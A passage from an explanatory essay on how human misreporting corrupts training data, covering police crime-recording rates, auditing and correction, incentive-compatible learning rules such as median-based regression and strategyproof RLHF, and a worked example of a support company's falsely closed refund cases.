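This rule never leaves honest students worse off, and no other rule meeting the same conditions gives a better balance between few checks and accurate grades. For a police department, the equivalent would be to check most often the entries that are most convenient for the department, such as lost property and thefts just under $1,000. But the rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth. It also assumes that a heavier penalty deters false reports, whereas in Gibilisco and Horz's model a heavier penalty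 can backfire.

Auditors can check some categories of record more heavily than others without biasing their estimate of errors, as long as they write down each record's chance of selection. If they check 10% of petit larcenies and 2% of lost-property reports, each error they find counts as 10 in the first category and 50 in the second.

### Correcting with the recording rate

Once engineers know the recording rates, they can divide each recorded total by its rate. The table shows the results for the two precincts, and for A again with a mistaken rate.

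| Precinct | Recorded thefts | Recording rate used | Estimated thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.70 | 100 |
| B | 76 | 0.95 | 80 |
| A, with the wrong rate | 70 | 0.90 | 78 |

The correct rates restore the true figures and order. If the engineers use a rate of 0.90 for A, they get an estimate of 78 thefts, and A still appears to have fewer than B. The order is right only if they use a rate for A below 70/80, or 0.875.

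An auditor who reads only written reports could easily arrive at 0.90. Suppose officers in A wrote reports on 78 of the 100 thefts and classified 70 of them correctly. The auditor would find that 70 of 78 reports are correct, or about 90%. Dividing 70 by 0.90 then gives about 78, which is the number of written reports, not the number of thefts.

Too small a sample can cause the same mistake. If auditors trace 20 known thefts in A and find 14 in the record, their estimate is 0.70, with a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.90. With 100 known thefts, the range narrows to between 0.61 and 0.79, which gives 89 to 115 thefts in A, all above B's 80.

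A correction may also cover only one of the steps at which crimes are lost from the records. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) uses a victim survey to adjust for violent crimes that victims never reported. It warns that its arrest rates are upper limits, partly because police may not record every crime that victims report. Suppose victims report 50 of 100 assaults, and police record 40 of those and make 10 arrests. Dividing 40 by the 50% reporting rate gives 80 assaults and an arrest rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

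More elaborate methods can correct several categories at once. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data* (2023), for instance, estimates crime counts in Colorado while allowing for police misclassification. These methods still depend on what the engineers know or assume about the errors. A correction can also repair a district's total without showing where in the district the missing crimes happened, as in the Bogotá simulation.

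### Training, testing and limiting use

Engineers can also train directly on the checked records. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this on a model that helps check solutions to mathematical problems and was trained partly on supposed errors in faulty solutions. Screening these supposed errors before training raised the model's score by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points on three sets of test problems. The gain is modest, and the wrong labels were mistakes, since nobody had an interest in falsifying them.

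Checked records are probably more valuable for testing a model than for training it. In the two-precinct example, the model that puts the precincts in the wrong order scores better against the raw record, but it would score worse against a checked sample. Testing also needs far fewer records than training. But the sample must contain enough cases from each precinct or category to show the differences in recording that cause the problem.

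When engineers cannot estimate the rates well, they can limit what people use the model for. Suppose they know only that every precinct records between 70% and 95% of its thefts. They can be certain that one precinct has more thefts than another only if its recorded total is more than 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, times as high. Totals of 70 and 76 are too close, so the department should not rank A and B. It could still act on totals of 70 and 140. Brantingham makes a similar point about forecasts: some downgrading will not take a very high-risk location off the patrol list, but it can easily remove one near the cut-off.

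This safeguard means the department can't use the model for some of the decisions it bought it for. The safeguard also relies on people remembering the limit, and a forecast meant only for planning patrols can later become a target for commanders.

### Learning rules that discourage lying

Some researchers have tried to design learning rules under which nobody gains by misreporting data. A rule is incentive-compatible if no one who supplies data can get a result they prefer by misreporting it, whatever the other suppliers do.

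Suppose a clothing chain sends the same number of coats to each of three stores, which need 60, 80 and 130. If the chain uses the mean of their requests and they all ask for what they need, each store gets 90. But the third store can raise the mean to the 130 it needs by asking for 250. If the chain uses the median, each store gets 80, and the third store cannot raise that by asking for more. It could only lower the median, by asking for fewer than 80, which would leave it worse off. The store that needs 60 cannot gain by lying either.

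In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) extended this to models that fit a line or curve to data. The median minimises total absolute error, while the mean minimises total squared error. They proved that if each source cares about the prediction at a single point, fitting by absolute error is incentive-compatible, even against groups of sources who lie together. Fitting by squared error, the more common method, generally isn't.

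The theorem assumes that every source wants an accurate prediction for itself, that the learner knows which cases exist, and that a source can change only the labels. A police department breaks all three conditions. A commander wants a low crime count rather than an accurate one, and officers can rewrite the features or never file the case. If the three stores were precincts with 60, 80 and 130 thefts, the commander with 130 could report none and lower the median from 80 to 60. Most importantly, New York's officers were answering to their superiors, so a different learning rule in Patternizr would not have changed what they gained from a false report.

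The researchers' own business example has a similar problem. The fashion company Zara predicted demand partly from store managers' requests, and managers' pay depended heavily on sales. Research that Dekel and colleagues quote found that managers often asked for more stock than they needed, and a manager who always wants more stock does not want an accurate forecast either.

Making a rule incentive-compatible, so that no source gains by misreporting, can also make it less accurate. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) proved that any such rule for fitting a line has, in the worst case, at least twice the smallest possible squared error. When each source supplies many data points and receives no payment, Dekel and colleagues could guarantee an absolute error of at most three times the minimum, and only for the simplest models.

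Preventing manipulation can worsen results more for chatbots. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They proved that a single person who misreports can, in the worst case, make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But with k people, any method that leaves nobody able to gain by lying can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. Their compromise takes a median of what the model learns from each person. It leaves only a small gain from lying if each person supplies enough varied data and some further conditions hold.

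When a developer buys data, the way it pays contributors can help keep them honest. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) addresses contributors who fabricate data to earn more, when the buyer has no true data to compare it with. It bases rewards on a statistical comparison between data sets, so a contributor does best by sending genuine data if the others do too. This would do little against a distortion that all the contributors share, and it could penalise an honest contributor whose customers really are different.

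### A support company's logs

A hypothetical company answers customers' messages for an online retailer, and a developer wants to train an AI agent on the company's logs. In one month the company handles 8,000 delivery questions and 2,000 requests for refunds that the retailer owes. Its team managers earn a bonus based on the share of cases that their staff mark as solved.

The developer asks for a check before training. The retailer compares the refund cases with its payment records, and an outside firm phones a random sample of customers who had asked about deliveries. The check finds no cases that staff had wrongly marked as unsolved.

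| Kind of case | Cases | Marked as solved | Share of those really solved | Really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery question | 8,000 | 7,600 (95%) | 98% | 7,448 (93%) |
| Refund | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 70% | 1,260 (63%) |

In 540 cases, staff marked a refund as solved but the money never arrived. Refunds therefore look almost as successful in the log as delivery questions. An agent trained on the log would learn to imitate those 540 conversations.

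The developer can relabel the 540 cases as failures, because the payment records identify each one. It has checked only a sample of the delivery cases, but an error rate of 2% is probably tolerable there. The developer then tests the agent on checked refund and delivery cases. The agent answers delivery questions but passes refund requests to a person until it does well on refunds.

The company also has to change how it makes the log. Staff outside the teams decide whether a case is solved, and the software keeps a record of every change of status. The random sample includes cases marked as duplicates, spam or abandoned, since those labels are the easiest way to hide an unhappy customer's case. Once the agent starts work, it will write part of the log itself, so the developer compares the log with the model provider's copy of each exchange. The developer still needs the payment records, because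 the provider's copy can show that the agent promised a refund but not that the customer received it.

These checks would require each party to disclose things that companies often keep private.

| Party | What it would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Support company | How it pays and ranks its staff; what "solved" means and when the definition changed; the full history of each case; which kinds of case it withheld and how many |
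| Maker of the support software | Any rule that closes cases automatically, such as after a day's silence |
| Retailer | Which refunds it paid, matched to case numbers; complaints that reached it directly |
| Developer | How it chose the checked sample; the error rate for each kind of case; results on both checked and unchecked cases; the tasks for which the agent is not ready |
| Model provider | Its stored copies of the agent's exchanges, with customers' personal details protected |

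Disclosure is riskiest for the support company, because its managers could lose their bonuses and it might lose its contract. The developer could make disclosure easier by agreeing not to pass on results for individual teams. If the retailer refused to share its payment records, the developer could not tell the 540 false successes from the 1,260 real ones. The safest choice would then be to leave refunds out of the training data and keep the delivery questions.
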